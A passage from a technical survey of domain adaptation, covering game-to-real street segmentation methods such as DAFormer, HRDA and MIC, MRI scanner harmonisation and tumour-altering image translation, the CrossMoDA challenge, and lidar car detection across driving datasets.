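With a second, stronger network, feature alignment alone raised mIoU from 21.7 to 31.7, translation alone to 37.0, and the two together to 39.5. Translation probably worked without the semantic loss because the two domains differ so much in surface appearance. The generator toned down the game's vivid colours and smoothed its rough roads, and neither change affects which pixels are road. It also tended to add a hood ornament at the bottom of the frame, which probably didn't affect the labels.

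In a test on synthetic streets in different seasons, the generator made a more serious error. When translating autumn into winter, it put snow on the pavements but not on the roads, although the winter images had snow on both.

### Aligning the label maps

*Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) changed the network and also applied the domain head to the predicted label maps. Game and real streets may differ in colour and texture, but correct label maps of both usually have road at the bottom and sky at the top. The domain head therefore penalises label maps that don't look like those of a street.

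This method reached 42.4, compared with 65.1 for a target-trained network. A comparison in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) lists the method's source-only score as 37.1, so adaptation added 5.3 points and closed about a fifth of the gap. CyCADA had gained more than 17 points, but from a much weaker starting network. CyCADA's first network scored below 37.1 even after adaptation.

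### DAFormer and the averaged teacher

Self-training then overtook adversarial alignment. By 2021 the best published method had reached 57.5, and DAFormer raised this to 68.3.

DAFormer has a student network and a teacher network. The teacher predicts a pseudo-label for every pixel of a photograph. The student learns from the true labels of game frames and from the teacher's labels for photographs, which it sees with changed colours, blurring and pasted-in pieces of other images. After each step, the teacher's weights φ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

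φ ← αφ + (1 − α)θ.

With α = 0.99, half of the teacher's weighted average comes from the student's weights over roughly the last 69 training steps. The final version of DAFormer uses α = 0.999, which raises this to about 690 of the 40,000 steps. An error the student makes for only a few steps therefore barely changes the pseudo-labels. The labels change more slowly than FixMatch's but are not fixed for a whole round like Noisy Student's. Averaging still can't correct a mistake that the student makes consistently.

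DAFormer also gives less weight to photographs on which the teacher is less confident. It multiplies each photograph's loss by the share of pixels for which the teacher's confidence exceeds 0.968. If 60% of the pixels pass, every pseudo-label in the photograph gets a weight of 0.6, including the uncertain ones.

### Showing rare classes early

Hoyer and colleagues noticed that the network learned to recognize bicycles at different times in different runs, depending on the random order of the game frames. The later it began to learn them, the worse its final score was. Their explanation is that a network that has seen few bicycles labels them as something more common, and self-training then reinforces the mistake.

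Rare-class sampling shows such classes more often. Let f be the share of all game pixels that belong to a class. For each training frame, DAFormer first draws a class with probability proportional to

exp((1 − f) / T), with T = 0.01,

and then picks a random frame that contains it. Suppose there were only three classes, with bicycles covering 0.1% of the pixels, buses 1% and road 98.9%. The sampler would pick bicycles 71% of the time, buses 29% and road almost never. The network would still see plenty of road, because frames with bicycles and buses also contain it.

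DAFormer trains more often on images that contain rare classes, which raised mIoU from 58.2 to 64.0. Choosing every class equally often raised it to only 62.0. DAFormer also adds a loss that keeps the network's features for objects such as buses close to those it learned from ImageNet's real photographs. The two together raised mIoU to 66.2, and smaller changes to the training and the network raised it to 68.3. DAFormer scored 65 on trains, where the previous best method had scored 1.

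### Resolution and context: HRDA and MIC

Most adaptation methods shrank Cityscapes images to half their width and height to save memory, which makes distant traffic lights hard to see. *HRDA* (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, 2022) instead trains on two crops of each image, a large one at half resolution that shows the layout of the street and a smaller one from within it that shows details at full resolution. The network learns how much weight to give each crop in each region, because full resolution isn't always better. On a pavement, for example, it shows surface texture that may differ between the game and real streets. HRDA reached a mean IoU of 73.8%.

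*MIC* (Hoyer, Dai and colleagues, 2022) trains the network to make more use of context. It hides 70% of a photograph in square patches, and the student must label the whole scene, including the hidden parts. The teacher sees the complete photograph and supplies the pseudo-labels. A patch of grey paving could be road or pavement, but a visible kerb helps the student decide. Adding this method to HRDA raised the score to 75.9.

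### How much came from a better network

DAFormer also replaced the network. Most earlier studies had used DeepLabV2, a convolutional network already outdated for ordinary segmentation. Hoyer and colleagues compared it with SegFormer, a Transformer, which combines information from different parts of an image according to how strongly they are related. They trained both with plain self-training and an averaged teacher, without DAFormer's other improvements.

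| Network | Source-only | Self-trained | Target-trained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV2 | 34.3 | 54.2 | 72.1 | 53% |
| SegFormer | 45.6 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 41% |

The Transformer's advantage was 11.3 points without adaptation and 4.0 points with it, so adaptation helped the better network less, as it had on Office-31.

Rare-class sampling and the ImageNet loss changed this. They raised the Transformer's source-only score to 50.7 and its self-trained score to 66.2, a gain of 15.5 points from self-training. A target-trained version scored about 77, so self-training closed about 60% of the gap. *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies* (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, 2023) later extended the same techniques to domain generalisation, where no target images are available.

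The MIC study ran the later methods on both the old network and DAFormer's, so the effects of network and method can be separated.

| Adaptation method | DeepLabV2 | DAFormer's network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial alignment | 44.2 | – |
| DAFormer's training | 56.0 | 68.3 |
| HRDA | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| HRDA with MIC | 64.2 | 75.9 |

MIC scores 31.7 points higher than adversarial alignment. Better training methods on the old network account for 20.0 of these points, and the new network adds the other 11.7.

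Some of the 20 points came from HRDA's higher resolution, which would also help a target-trained network. Target-trained networks using full-size images had already reached about 85, so MIC's 75.9 still left a gap of about 9 points. The gap looks smaller against DAFormer's target-trained score of 77.6 because that score comes from half-size images.

### Foundation models without target images

Foundation models have since reached similar scores without adaptation. In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) fine-tuned a large version of DINOv2 on GTA5 alone, and it scored 71.8 on Cityscapes. That is higher than DAFormer's adapted score and two points below HRDA's. *GIFT* (2026) compares five methods for fine-tuning foundation models on GTA5 without target images, and they scored between 66.2 and 71.8 on Cityscapes. But DINOv2 learned from a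 vast collection of real images, which may well have included streets like those in Cityscapes, so "source-only" here means only that the fine-tuning used no target images.

Englert and colleagues then measured what adaptation adds, using VFM-UDA++ (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025), a method built for foundation models. It combines an averaged teacher, masked images and a loss that keeps the features close to the pretrained ones. The same network trained on all the Cityscapes labels scored 85.0.

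| Labelled source data | Source-only | Adapted | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 61% |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | 54% |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 34% |
| BDD100K (real) | 77.7 | 80.3 | 36% |
| BDD100K, Mapillary, ACDC (real) | 83.0 | 82.7 | none |

The first three rows use synthetic images and the last two use real street photographs from other collections. The gain from adaptation shrank as the source data became more varied, and it disappeared when the source data came from three real collections. The 0.3-point difference in the last row could be due to chance.

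Adaptation also made the choice of source data matter less. Source-only scores range over 11 points, but adapted scores range over only 3. For example, replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the source-only score by 3.8 points but the adapted score by only 0.7. This helps teams without target labels, who can't easily tell which synthetic collection suits their streets. Englert and colleagues recommend adaptation as a fallback for such cases, but they doubt that a few extra points justify the more complicated training for mainstream autonomous driving.

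Adapting networks to Cityscapes also improved their results on WildDash2, a collection of varied and difficult street scenes that no model had trained on. The adapted networks scored between 0.8 and 3.5 points higher there than source-only ones.

Labelling a few target images helped more than adaptation without labels. The model trained on GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn scored 79.7. Adaptation without labels reached 81.5, and fine-tuning the model on 186 labelled Cityscapes photographs reached 83.0. Using both gave 85.1, the same as training on all 2,975 labelled photographs. At an hour and a half per photograph, labelling 186 takes about 280 hours, compared with about 4,500 for the full set.

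### Why this shift suits the methods

Self-training needs a model that already labels most of the target data correctly. Even CyCADA's weak first network labelled 54% of real pixels correctly before adaptation, and later networks started from much higher scores.

Game and real streets also share a layout. Cars drive on roads, riders sit on bicycles and pavements run beside the road. If these relations hold in both domains, a network can use them to interpret unfamiliar textures. MIC's gains support this explanation, since its training forces the network to rely on surroundings. Hoyer and colleagues warn that context can also mislead a model, which might mistake a cow on a road for a horse.

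The broad class proportions are probably similar too, since road, buildings and sky fill much of most street images. That would avoid the changes in proportions that harmed alignment and self-training in RLSbench, the benchmark that varies them deliberately. But none of these street experiments changed the proportions on purpose, so we can't tell from them how much the similarity helped.

The number of unlabelled photographs seems to matter less once there are a few thousand. When Englert and colleagues added Cityscapes' extra images to the unlabelled training data, the score fell from 79.8 to 79.5. Adding four other collections of real photographs instead raised it to 80.3.

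Researchers could also use target labels while developing their methods. DAFormer reports scores from the last training step, whereas some earlier studies used target labels to choose which step to report. But it compared networks and training techniques on the same 500 labelled photographs used for the final score, which probably inflates the result a little. Large changes to the strength of rare-class sampling or the ImageNet loss moved the score by at most 1.3 points, far less than the gain from self-training.

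Adaptation did not fix differences in labelling. In Cityscapes, the whole wheel of a bicycle counts as bicycle, including the gaps between the spokes, while in GTA5 only the tyre and spokes do. DAFormer follows the GTA5 rule on real photographs, which lowers its score. This is a small case of concept shift, which Hoyer and colleagues suggest handling with a few target labels.

### Night, bad weather and other cities

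Adaptation worked less well from day to night, which suggests that a shared layout is not enough. Hoyer and colleagues tested MIC with labelled Cityscapes photographs as the source. It scored 60.2 on Dark Zurich, a set of night-time street photographs, and 70.4 on ACDC, which contains fog, night, rain and snow. Both scores are below the 75.9 it had reached on clear Cityscapes scenes, even though the source labels now came from real streets instead of a game.

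These results lack target-trained scores, so the lower numbers alone don't prove that adaptation closed less of the gap. They do show that scores can be low even with a familiar layout when much of the image is dark. Masking helped most at night, adding 4.3 points to HRDA's score, compared with 2.1 when adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes. This fits the idea that context helps more when objects are hard to see.

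Hoyer and colleagues turned off the random colour changes in the masking step for night-time targets, because the changes could destroy what little contrast the images had. But similar colour changes had been one of the most useful parts of training on the tumour slides.

The gap that adaptation has to close is smaller between real cities. A foundation model trained on BDD100K, a dataset of American driving scenes, scored 77.7 on Cityscapes without adaptation, and adaptation added 2.6 points. In the other direction, the methods compared in *GIFT* scored between 63.5 and 67.4 on BDD100K after training on Cityscapes, without using any BDD100K images. The same methods scored 60.4 to 62.0 after training on GTA5, so labeled real images from another continent were more useful than labeled images from the game.

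## Brain scans: matching scanners, and translations that add or remove tumours

Game frames and street photographs differ in style but store brightness on the same scale, whereas magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners have no common scale. An MRI scanner sends radio pulses into a patient in a strong magnetic field and records the signal from hydrogen atoms in the tissue. Its software converts that signal into grey values with no fixed unit, so a value of 300 could represent grey matter on one scanner and fluid on another.

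The image also depends on the strength of the magnet and on the protocol, meaning the timings and other settings for a scan. Fluid is dark in a T1-weighted scan and bright in a T2-weighted one. Even scans with the same name can differ widely. *crossMoDA Challenge* (Wijethilake, Dorent and colleagues, 2025) describes high-resolution T2 scans from hospitals in London and Tilburg. The London scanner repeated its pulses every 9.4 milliseconds and the Tilburg scanner every 2,700 milliseconds.

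Researchers call the removal of such differences harmonisation. The simplest form shifts and rescales each scan so that the values inside the brain have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If fluid, grey matter and white matter have the values 50, 100 and 150 on one scanner and 100, 200 and 300 on another, two scans of the same brain would match after rescaling. But if the second scanner gives 20, 130 and 150, no shift or rescaling can make the scans match, because grey matter is much closer to white matter than to fluid on that scanner and halfway between them on the first.

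### Recognising the site after careful preparation

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, tested how much of this difference remains after careful preparation. They used T1 scans of 592 people, half from the Cambridge study Cam-CAN and half from UK Biobank, and matched the two groups by age and sex. Both studies used Siemens scanners with the same field strength and very similar protocols, so the two sets of scans probably differed less than those in most pooled data.

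The researchers removed the skull from each scan, corrected uneven brightness, aligned the brains and rescaled the values. A simple classifier still identified which study a scan came from with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also stretched every brain to a standard size, accuracy rose to 98.8%. They suggest that the stretching may leave traces, because software estimates values between the original measurements. Accuracy was between 80% and 97% even with maps of grey matter, which should mostly reflect anatomy.

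They then trained classifiers to predict a person's sex, with and without the stretching. Men have larger brains on average, and stretching removes that cue.

| Training data | Test data | Brain size kept | Brain size removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cam-CAN | Cam-CAN | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| UK Biobank | Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |
| UK Biobank | UK Biobank | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| Cam-CAN | UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
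| Cam-CAN women, UK Biobank men | The same mixture | 94.6% | 99.0% |

When the model could use brain size, training on the other study lowered performance by only about 3 points. Without brain size, performance fell by 7 points on UK Biobank and 16 on Cam-CAN. Brain size is much the same on any scanner, but the subtler cues that remained evidently differ between scanners.

In the last row, all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, so a classifier could predict sex by recognising the study. It scored 99.0%, almost the same as the 98.8% for identifying the study. A team that pooled such data and tested on scans from the same pool would not notice the problem.

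Some harmonisation methods learn the correction from data. *Overview of Scanner Invariant Representations* (2020) describes one by Moyer and colleagues, which converts scans into an intermediate representation that omits information about the scanner or site. Like feature alignment, the method can remove signs of disease when one site treats sicker patients.

### An early success with head injuries

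Adversarial alignment of brain scans worked in an early test. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation in brain lesion segmentation with adversarial networks* (2016), Kamnitsas, Baumgartner and colleagues trained a network to outline damaged tissue in people with head injuries. The source data were labelled scans of 61 patients, and the target data were scans of 41 patients from a different scanner.

Each patient had five kinds of scan, four of them the same in both sets. The fifth was a gradient-echo scan in the source set and a susceptibility-weighted scan in the target set. Both show bleeding, but the susceptibility-weighted scan is more sensitive to it.

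The usual score for outlines is the Dice score,

2 × shared volume / (volume marked by the model + volume marked by the expert).

If both mark 100 voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, and agree on 60 of them, the Dice score is 120/200 = 60%.

| Training | Dice score on the target |
|---|---|
| Source labels, with the fifth scan simply swapped at test time | 15.7% |
| Source labels, four shared scans only | 59.7% |
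| Source labels and unlabelled target scans, all five scans | 62.7% |
| Target labels | 63.5% |
| Source and target labels | 66.5% |

The network failed when one kind of scan was swapped for the other. It found 80% of the damaged tissue, but about 90% of what it marked was healthy. Leaving out the fifth scan avoided this problem, but the network then missed small bleeds that only that scan shows. The adapted network could use the new scan and found some of these bleeds, although it had no expert outlines for that scan.

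Kamnitsas and colleagues adapted DANN to this task and connected its domain head to layers at four depths of the network. Early layers extract texture and contrast, which depend on the scanner, but if only early layers are aligned, later layers can recover the differences. Connecting the domain head to the last hidden layer alone gave 61.3%.

They also used separate samples for the two tasks. Damaged tissue is rare, so they trained the network to outline it on source samples selected to contain extra damage. They couldn't select target samples this way because the target data had no labels. If they had trained the domain head on the damage-rich source samples, it could have used the amount of damage to identify the source, and alignment might then have removed signs of damage from the network's features. They therefore gave the domain head random samples from both sets.

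Adaptation closed 79% of the gap to the network trained on target labels, but that network learned from only about 20 labelled patients at a time. Adaptation closed 44% of the gap to the network trained on both sets of labels. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because scores varied by about 20 points between patients and the researchers used the target labels to compare their designs.

### Tumours that appear and disappear

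Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* how image translation can change a diagnosis. The technique seems well suited to MRI because it could turn one kind of scan into another that the patient never had.

The researchers used synthetic brain images, half of them with tumours, to train three models to turn FLAIR images into T1 images. FLAIR images are similar to T2 images, but normal fluid appears dark. One model, CycleGAN, learned from unpaired images, while the other two learned from pairs showing the same brain in both forms. The researchers trained each model 11 times, raising the share of tumour images in the target data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. CycleGAN's source data always contained 50% tumour images, but for the paired models the share in the source data changed with the share in the target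 data.

Each of the 33 trained models translated the same 300 held-out images, 53% of which showed a tumour, and a separate classifier judged the results. If a model had preserved the tumours, the share of its translations classified as showing a tumour would not depend on the mixture in its training data. With CycleGAN, that share increased with the share of tumours in the target data. At the extremes, a CycleGAN trained on healthy target images removed tumours, and one trained only on tumour images added them to healthy brains.

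The adversarial loss causes this. Suppose 50 of 100 translated images show a tumour, but only 10 of 100 real T1 images do, and the two sets otherwise look the same. The discriminator's best estimate is then a 10/60 = 17% chance that an image with a tumour is real, and a 90/140 = 64% chance for one without. The generator's loss is lower when the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real, so training pushes it to erase tumours.

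This pressure stops only when a tenth of the translated images show a tumour, and by then the generator has erased at least 40 of every 50 tumours. More generally, Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* that, in theory, training ends when generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator gives every image a 50% chance of being real. The arithmetic is the same as for feature alignment between domains with different label proportions.

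CycleGAN's cycle loss may not prevent this, even though it requires the second generator to restore the original image, including any tumour. Cohen and colleagues point to earlier work in which CycleGAN hid information in its translations. A generator could therefore erase the visible tumour but leave a faint pattern from which the second generator redraws it.

### Why paired images helped

One of the paired models used no discriminator. Its L1 loss is the average of

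|f(a) − b|,

where a is a FLAIR image, f(a) its translation and b the real T1 image of the same brain. If a shows a tumour, b shows it in the same place, so erasing the tumour increases the loss however rare tumours are in the training data. Nothing in this loss compares the overall share of tumours.

The L1 model was the most consistent of the three. It failed mainly when its training data contained no tumours, because it had no examples of how tumour tissue looks in a T1 image. The version trained only on tumour images could still translate healthy brains, probably because every tumour image also contains healthy tissue.

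The third model, a conditional GAN, has a discriminator that receives both the source image and its translation. Classifications of its output were more stable than with CycleGAN, but its pixel errors still changed with the share of tumours in the training data. Even in some examples where the classifier was right about all 33 translations, the tumour shrank or grew with the training mixture, mostly in the two adversarial models.

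Cohen and colleagues called the demonstration a caricature. The images were synthetic, some of the mixtures were extreme, and the classifier that judged the translations was only 80% accurate. Still, real collections can differ a lot in how many of their patients are ill, and balancing the known tumours wouldn't stop a translation from adding or removing signs of a disease that nobody has labelled. The researchers recommended that doctors not diagnose patients from translated scans, but they did not object to using such scans as training data, where a mistake affects one example rather than a patient's diagnosis.

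### CrossMoDA: translated scans as training data

The CrossMoDA challenge, which began in 2021, tests that safer use. Teams must outline a vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance, and the cochlea, the hearing organ beside it. The source data are expert-outlined T1 scans, taken after injecting a contrast agent that makes the tumour stand out. The target data are unlabelled T2 scans of other patients. Wijethilake and colleagues explain that T2 scans avoid the contrast agent, which has raised safety concerns, and are about ten times as cost-efficient.

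The most successful entries worked roughly like this:

1. Translate the labelled T1 scans into T2 scans.
2. Train a segmentation network on the translations with the original outlines.
3. Use this network to outline the real T2 scans.
4. Retrain it on both sets, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

*CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* (2022) reports best median Dice scores of 88.4% for the tumour and 85.7% for the cochlea, compared with 92.5% and 87.7% for networks trained on labelled T2 scans. Feature alignment, in contrast, failed on the tumours.

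The finished network receives only real T2 scans, so a translation error can harm its training but never alters the scan being examined. Self-training also adds real tumours to the training data. But the challenge is not a strong test of the failure that Cohen and colleagues found. The patients in both domains had a tumour, so CycleGAN's training did little to reward changing how many scans showed one.

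In *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self-training*, Sallé, Andrade-Miranda and colleagues (2023) found that translating scans with CycleGAN altered the tumours' appearance and weakened their contrast with the surrounding tissue. A tumour fills a small part of the image, so it has little influence on a loss computed over the whole image. The damage also varied between runs with identical settings.

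### Protecting the tumour, or varying it

One remedy is to penalise translations that lose the label, as CyCADA's semantic loss did for digits. For scans, researchers can train a segmentation network together with the translator. This network has to find the tumour's original outline in the translated scan, so its loss increases if the tumour has vanished or moved. Sallé and colleagues note that some strong CrossMoDA entries included such networks, which make the system more complicated.

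In *One Size does not Fit All*, Koskinioti, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead loosen the matching of features. Their method builds on optimal transport, which pairs source and target examples to minimise the total mismatch within pairs. Ordinary optimal transport has to use every example, so if half of the source images and a tenth of the target images show a tumour, at least 40% of the pairs join a tumour image to a healthy one.

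Koskinioti and colleagues use unbalanced optimal transport, which can leave examples unpaired but adds a penalty for doing so. The measure of mismatch also includes the difference between the source outline and the model's current outline of the target image, so wrong pseudo-labels can still produce bad pairs. The team reports better segmentation than earlier optimal-transport methods on several medical benchmarks.

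Sallé and colleagues accepted that CycleGAN would get tumours wrong and varied the tumours' appearance after translation. They multiplied the brightness inside each translated tumour by a factor between 0.6 and 1.5, then used a small generative model, trained on a single scan slice, to blend the changed tumour into the surrounding tissue. They chose the factors to cover the range of brightness in the real T2 scans, a range they estimated from pseudo-labels.

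On the 64 validation patients, the first segmentation network had a mean Dice score of 77.4% without this step and 84.7% with it. Three rounds of self-training raised these scores to 82.3% and 86.8%. Changing the brightness without blending gave 86.4% after self-training, which was not statistically significantly different from 86.8%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from multiplying the tumour's brightness, which needs no generative model.

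The full method ranked first for tumours in the 2022 challenge. Its mean Dice score was 85.9% on 270 test patients, and its worst was 50.2%, so it found at least part of the tumour in every patient.

### When more hospitals joined

The 2021 challenge used data from one London hospital. The 2022 edition added data from the hospital in Tilburg, so each domain now included images from different scanners. Sallé and colleagues trained CycleGAN three times on each choice of hospitals and measured how well a segmentation network then outlined tumours.

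| Scans used to train CycleGAN | Dice score in three runs | With varied and blended tumours |
|---|---|---|
| London | 67.9%, 66.8%, 71.1% | 83.2%, 75.2%, 81.6% |
| Tilburg | 29.0%, 28.4%, 31.2% | Not tried |
| Both | 24.3%, 74.3%, 47.4% | Not tried, 80.0%, 61.2% |

Among the runs without varied tumours, pooling the hospitals' scans produced both the best and the worst. Both used the same settings, so the 50-point difference between them came from chance in training. Sallé and colleagues could compare runs through the challenge's online scoring system. A hospital without labels would have to judge runs by eye, which the team says is common practice. The team trained its translator on London scans alone and relied on the varied tumours to cover Tilburg.

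Another 2022 entry, *Enhancing Data Diversity for Self-training Based Unsupervised Cross-modality Vestibular Schwannoma and Cochlea Segmentation*, trained several CycleGANs to produce T2 scans in each hospital's style. *IntraStyler* (2026) also creates different styles within the target domain.

In 2023 the organisers added routine scans from ten British sites, made between 2006 and 2019 on scanners from four manufacturers with three field strengths. The training data had grown from 105 labelled and 105 unlabelled scans to 227 labelled and 295 unlabelled. Wijethilake and colleagues found that outlines failed badly less often as the data grew more varied. The winning 2023 method also had fewer such failures on the 2021 and 2022 test scans.

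Wijethilake and colleagues conclude that varied data can improve results even on uniform scans. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, though, because the number of scans and the teams' methods also changed. Scores for the cochlea fell in 2023, probably, they say, because a new requirement to divide the tumour into the parts inside and outside the ear canal gave the networks an extra class to learn. They judge that tumour outlines still need to improve before clinics would accept them, although the leading teams' scores have begun to level off.

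Hospitals' need for this transfer is debatable. *A domain adaptation benchmark for T1-weighted brain magnetic resonance image segmentation* says the 2021 task has limited practical use, and proposes a benchmark of T1 scans from three manufacturers instead. Sallé and colleagues add that experts originally drew the cochlea on T2 scans, and the organisers copied those outlines to T1. The case for the transfer is stronger for the tumour in routine monitoring, where hospitals usually make only one of the two kinds of scan.

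### Unfamiliar scanners in 2025

CrossMoDA supplies unlabelled scans from each of its data sources for training, so its scores poorly predict how a method would perform on scans from hospitals that supplied none. In *All-in-one medical image-to-image translation*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 27,950 scans from seven public datasets to translate a scan into whichever kind the user describes in words. On datasets left out of training, its translations scored 24.3 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, compared with 20.4 to 23.3 for four earlier methods.

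That measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is −10 log₁₀ of the average squared error when brightness runs from 0 to 1. It barely changes when a small lesion is lost. If a 256-by-256-pixel image that scores 24.3 loses a 10-by-10-pixel lesion that differed from its surroundings by 0.3, the score falls only to about 24.1. Han and colleagues also ran a general segmentation model on the images before and after translation, and the two sets of outlines agreed best for their method. This check is more relevant, provided that the segmentation model outlines the lesion in the original image.

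The tendency to erase tumours can be useful. Some lesion detectors use a model trained only on scans of healthy brains to redraw a patient's scan. The model should reproduce healthy tissue well and lesions badly, so a large difference between the original scan and the redrawn version suggests a lesion. Many recent versions build on diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step.

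*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers, 2025) trained six detectors on healthy scans from six scanners, about 3,000 T1 and 3,000 T2. Dice scores ranged from about 3% to 65%, depending on the detector and the lesions. Two methods inspired by diffusion models outlined lesions best overall.

A new scanner also makes a scan differ from what the model has learned to draw. To separate this effect from that of lesion size, Frotscher and colleagues compared scans from familiar and unfamiliar scanners in stroke patients with similar amounts of damage. Most redrawing methods did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners when the damaged area was large. Most methods that compared a network's features with those of healthy brains were hardly affected, but they missed more small lesions.

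In healthy people, false alarms were most common on scanners with 1.5-tesla magnets, which are half as strong as the 3-tesla magnets used for the other scans in the same collection. The researchers attribute this to lower image quality and to the small number of 1.5-tesla scans in training. Training on more healthy scans brought only modest gains overall, and they conclude that the algorithms now limit these detectors more than the amount of data does.

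## New sensors: lidar on other cars and a second retinal scanner

A new lidar sensor can change both the measured values and how much of a scene they cover, whereas a new MRI scanner changes the grey values in a scan that still covers the whole brain. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. A typical unit on a car roof has a stack of lasers, called beams, that point at slightly different vertical angles and sweep around the car. It produces a point cloud, which is a list of positions in three dimensions.

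Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, compared five driving datasets with different sensors.

| Dataset | Recorded in | Lidar | Vertical range | Average car (length × width × height) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 64 beams | −24° to 4° | 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 m |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | Two stacked units of 32 beams | −26° to 25° | 4.51 × 1.96 × 1.69 m |
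| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 32 beams | −16° to 11° | 4.64 × 1.96 × 1.73 m |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | 40 or 64 beams, plus two bumper units of 40 | −29° to 5° | 4.73 × 1.91 × 1.71 m |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | 64 beams, plus four units of 200 | −18° to 2° | 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 m |

If the beams were evenly spaced, KITTI's would be 0.44° apart and nuScenes's 0.87°. At 30 metres, the gaps would be 23 and 46 centimetres, so about six of KITTI's beams and three of nuScenes's would hit a car 1.5 metres high. At 60 metres, three of KITTI's and one or two of nuScenes's would hit it. An average car in Waymo has about ten times as many lidar points as one in nuScenes.

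### The loss between datasets

A lidar detector draws a three-dimensional box around each car. Wang and colleagues counted a box as correct if its intersection-over-union with the true box, measured by volume, was above 70%. They trained a PointRCNN detector on each of the five datasets and tested each detector on all five. The table gives average precision for the easiest cars, those in full view within 30 metres.

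| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

On average, a detector scored 70.2 on its own dataset and 35.2 on the others. Torralba and Efros saw the same halving when they moved car classifiers between photo collections.

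Low scores on nuScenes partly reflect its sparse data, since even a detector trained on nuScenes scored only 38.1 there. For cars between 30 and 50 metres away, that detector scored 4.1, compared with 51.4 for a detector trained and tested on KITTI. Adaptation cannot restore reflections that the sensor never recorded. Yet the nuScenes detector did about as well on Lyft and Waymo as on nuScenes. Wang and colleagues concluded that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training.

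### Boxes of the wrong size

To find the cause of the losses, Wang and colleagues first relaxed the 70% overlap requirement. Scores on KITTI rose immediately, and with the requirement below 40%, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as those trained on KITTI. The detectors from other datasets had therefore been finding the cars but drawing inaccurate boxes around them.

The researchers then changed the size of each detected box to the car's true size but kept the box's position and direction. The KITTI detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1, and the Waymo detector's score on KITTI rose from 13.1 to 78.2.

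The bounding box of the average KITTI car has a volume of 9.6 cubic metres, and that of the average Waymo car 18.1. Even if the KITTI box lay entirely inside the Waymo box, the overlap would be only 9.6/18.1 = 53%. A detector that drew KITTI-sized boxes around average-sized Waymo cars could therefore find every one of them and still score zero.

Lidar measures only the near side of a car, so a detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data. Cars in the German data were smaller than those in the United States. Wang and colleagues note that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pick-up truck about five metres long, while Germany's was the four-metre Volkswagen Golf.

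A separate classifier could identify the dataset almost perfectly from the points on a single car. It seemed to rely more on point density and beam pattern than on the car's size, although size caused more of the detection errors. In the photo collections, too, the most recognisable difference was not necessarily the most harmful.

But PointRCNN resamples every scene to the same number of points, which hides part of the difference in density. A second detector, PIXOR, which does not resample, scored 9.8 when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI in a bird's-eye view, which ignores height. PointRCNN scored 51.9. Adding resampling raised PIXOR's score to 28.6. When PIXOR was trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, resampling lowered its score from 28.3 to 13.4.

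### Stretching the cars

Wang and colleagues' correction, which they call statistical normalization, changes the source data to match the target's average car size:

Δ = average target size − average source size.

From KITTI to Waymo, Δ is 0.91 metres in length, 0.49 in width and 0.26 in height. For a labelled KITTI car that measures 4.00 × 1.70 × 1.50 metres, the correction works like this:

1. Enlarge its box by Δ, to 4.91 × 2.19 × 1.76 metres.
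2. Stretch the lidar points inside the box by the same proportions. A point one metre in front of the car's centre moves to 1.23 metres, because 4.91/4.00 = 1.23.
3. Put the enlarged car back into the scene.
4. Do the same for every labelled car, then train the detector further on the altered scenes.

The table compares this correction with further training on ten labelled target scenes, averaged over five random choices of scenes. The percentages in brackets are how much of the gap was closed.

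| Source → target | Source-only | Size correction | Ten labelled scenes | Target-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 (68%) | 49.2 (71%) | 57.8 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 (43%) | 21.7 (34%) | 38.1 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 (56%) | 70.9 (80%) | 85.3 |
| Argoverse → KITTI | 33.9 | 46.1 (25%) | 49.7 (33%) | 82.5 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 13.4 | 35.6 (32%) | 58.7 (66%) | 82.5 |
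| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 48.7 (51%) | 67.0 (78%) | 82.5 |

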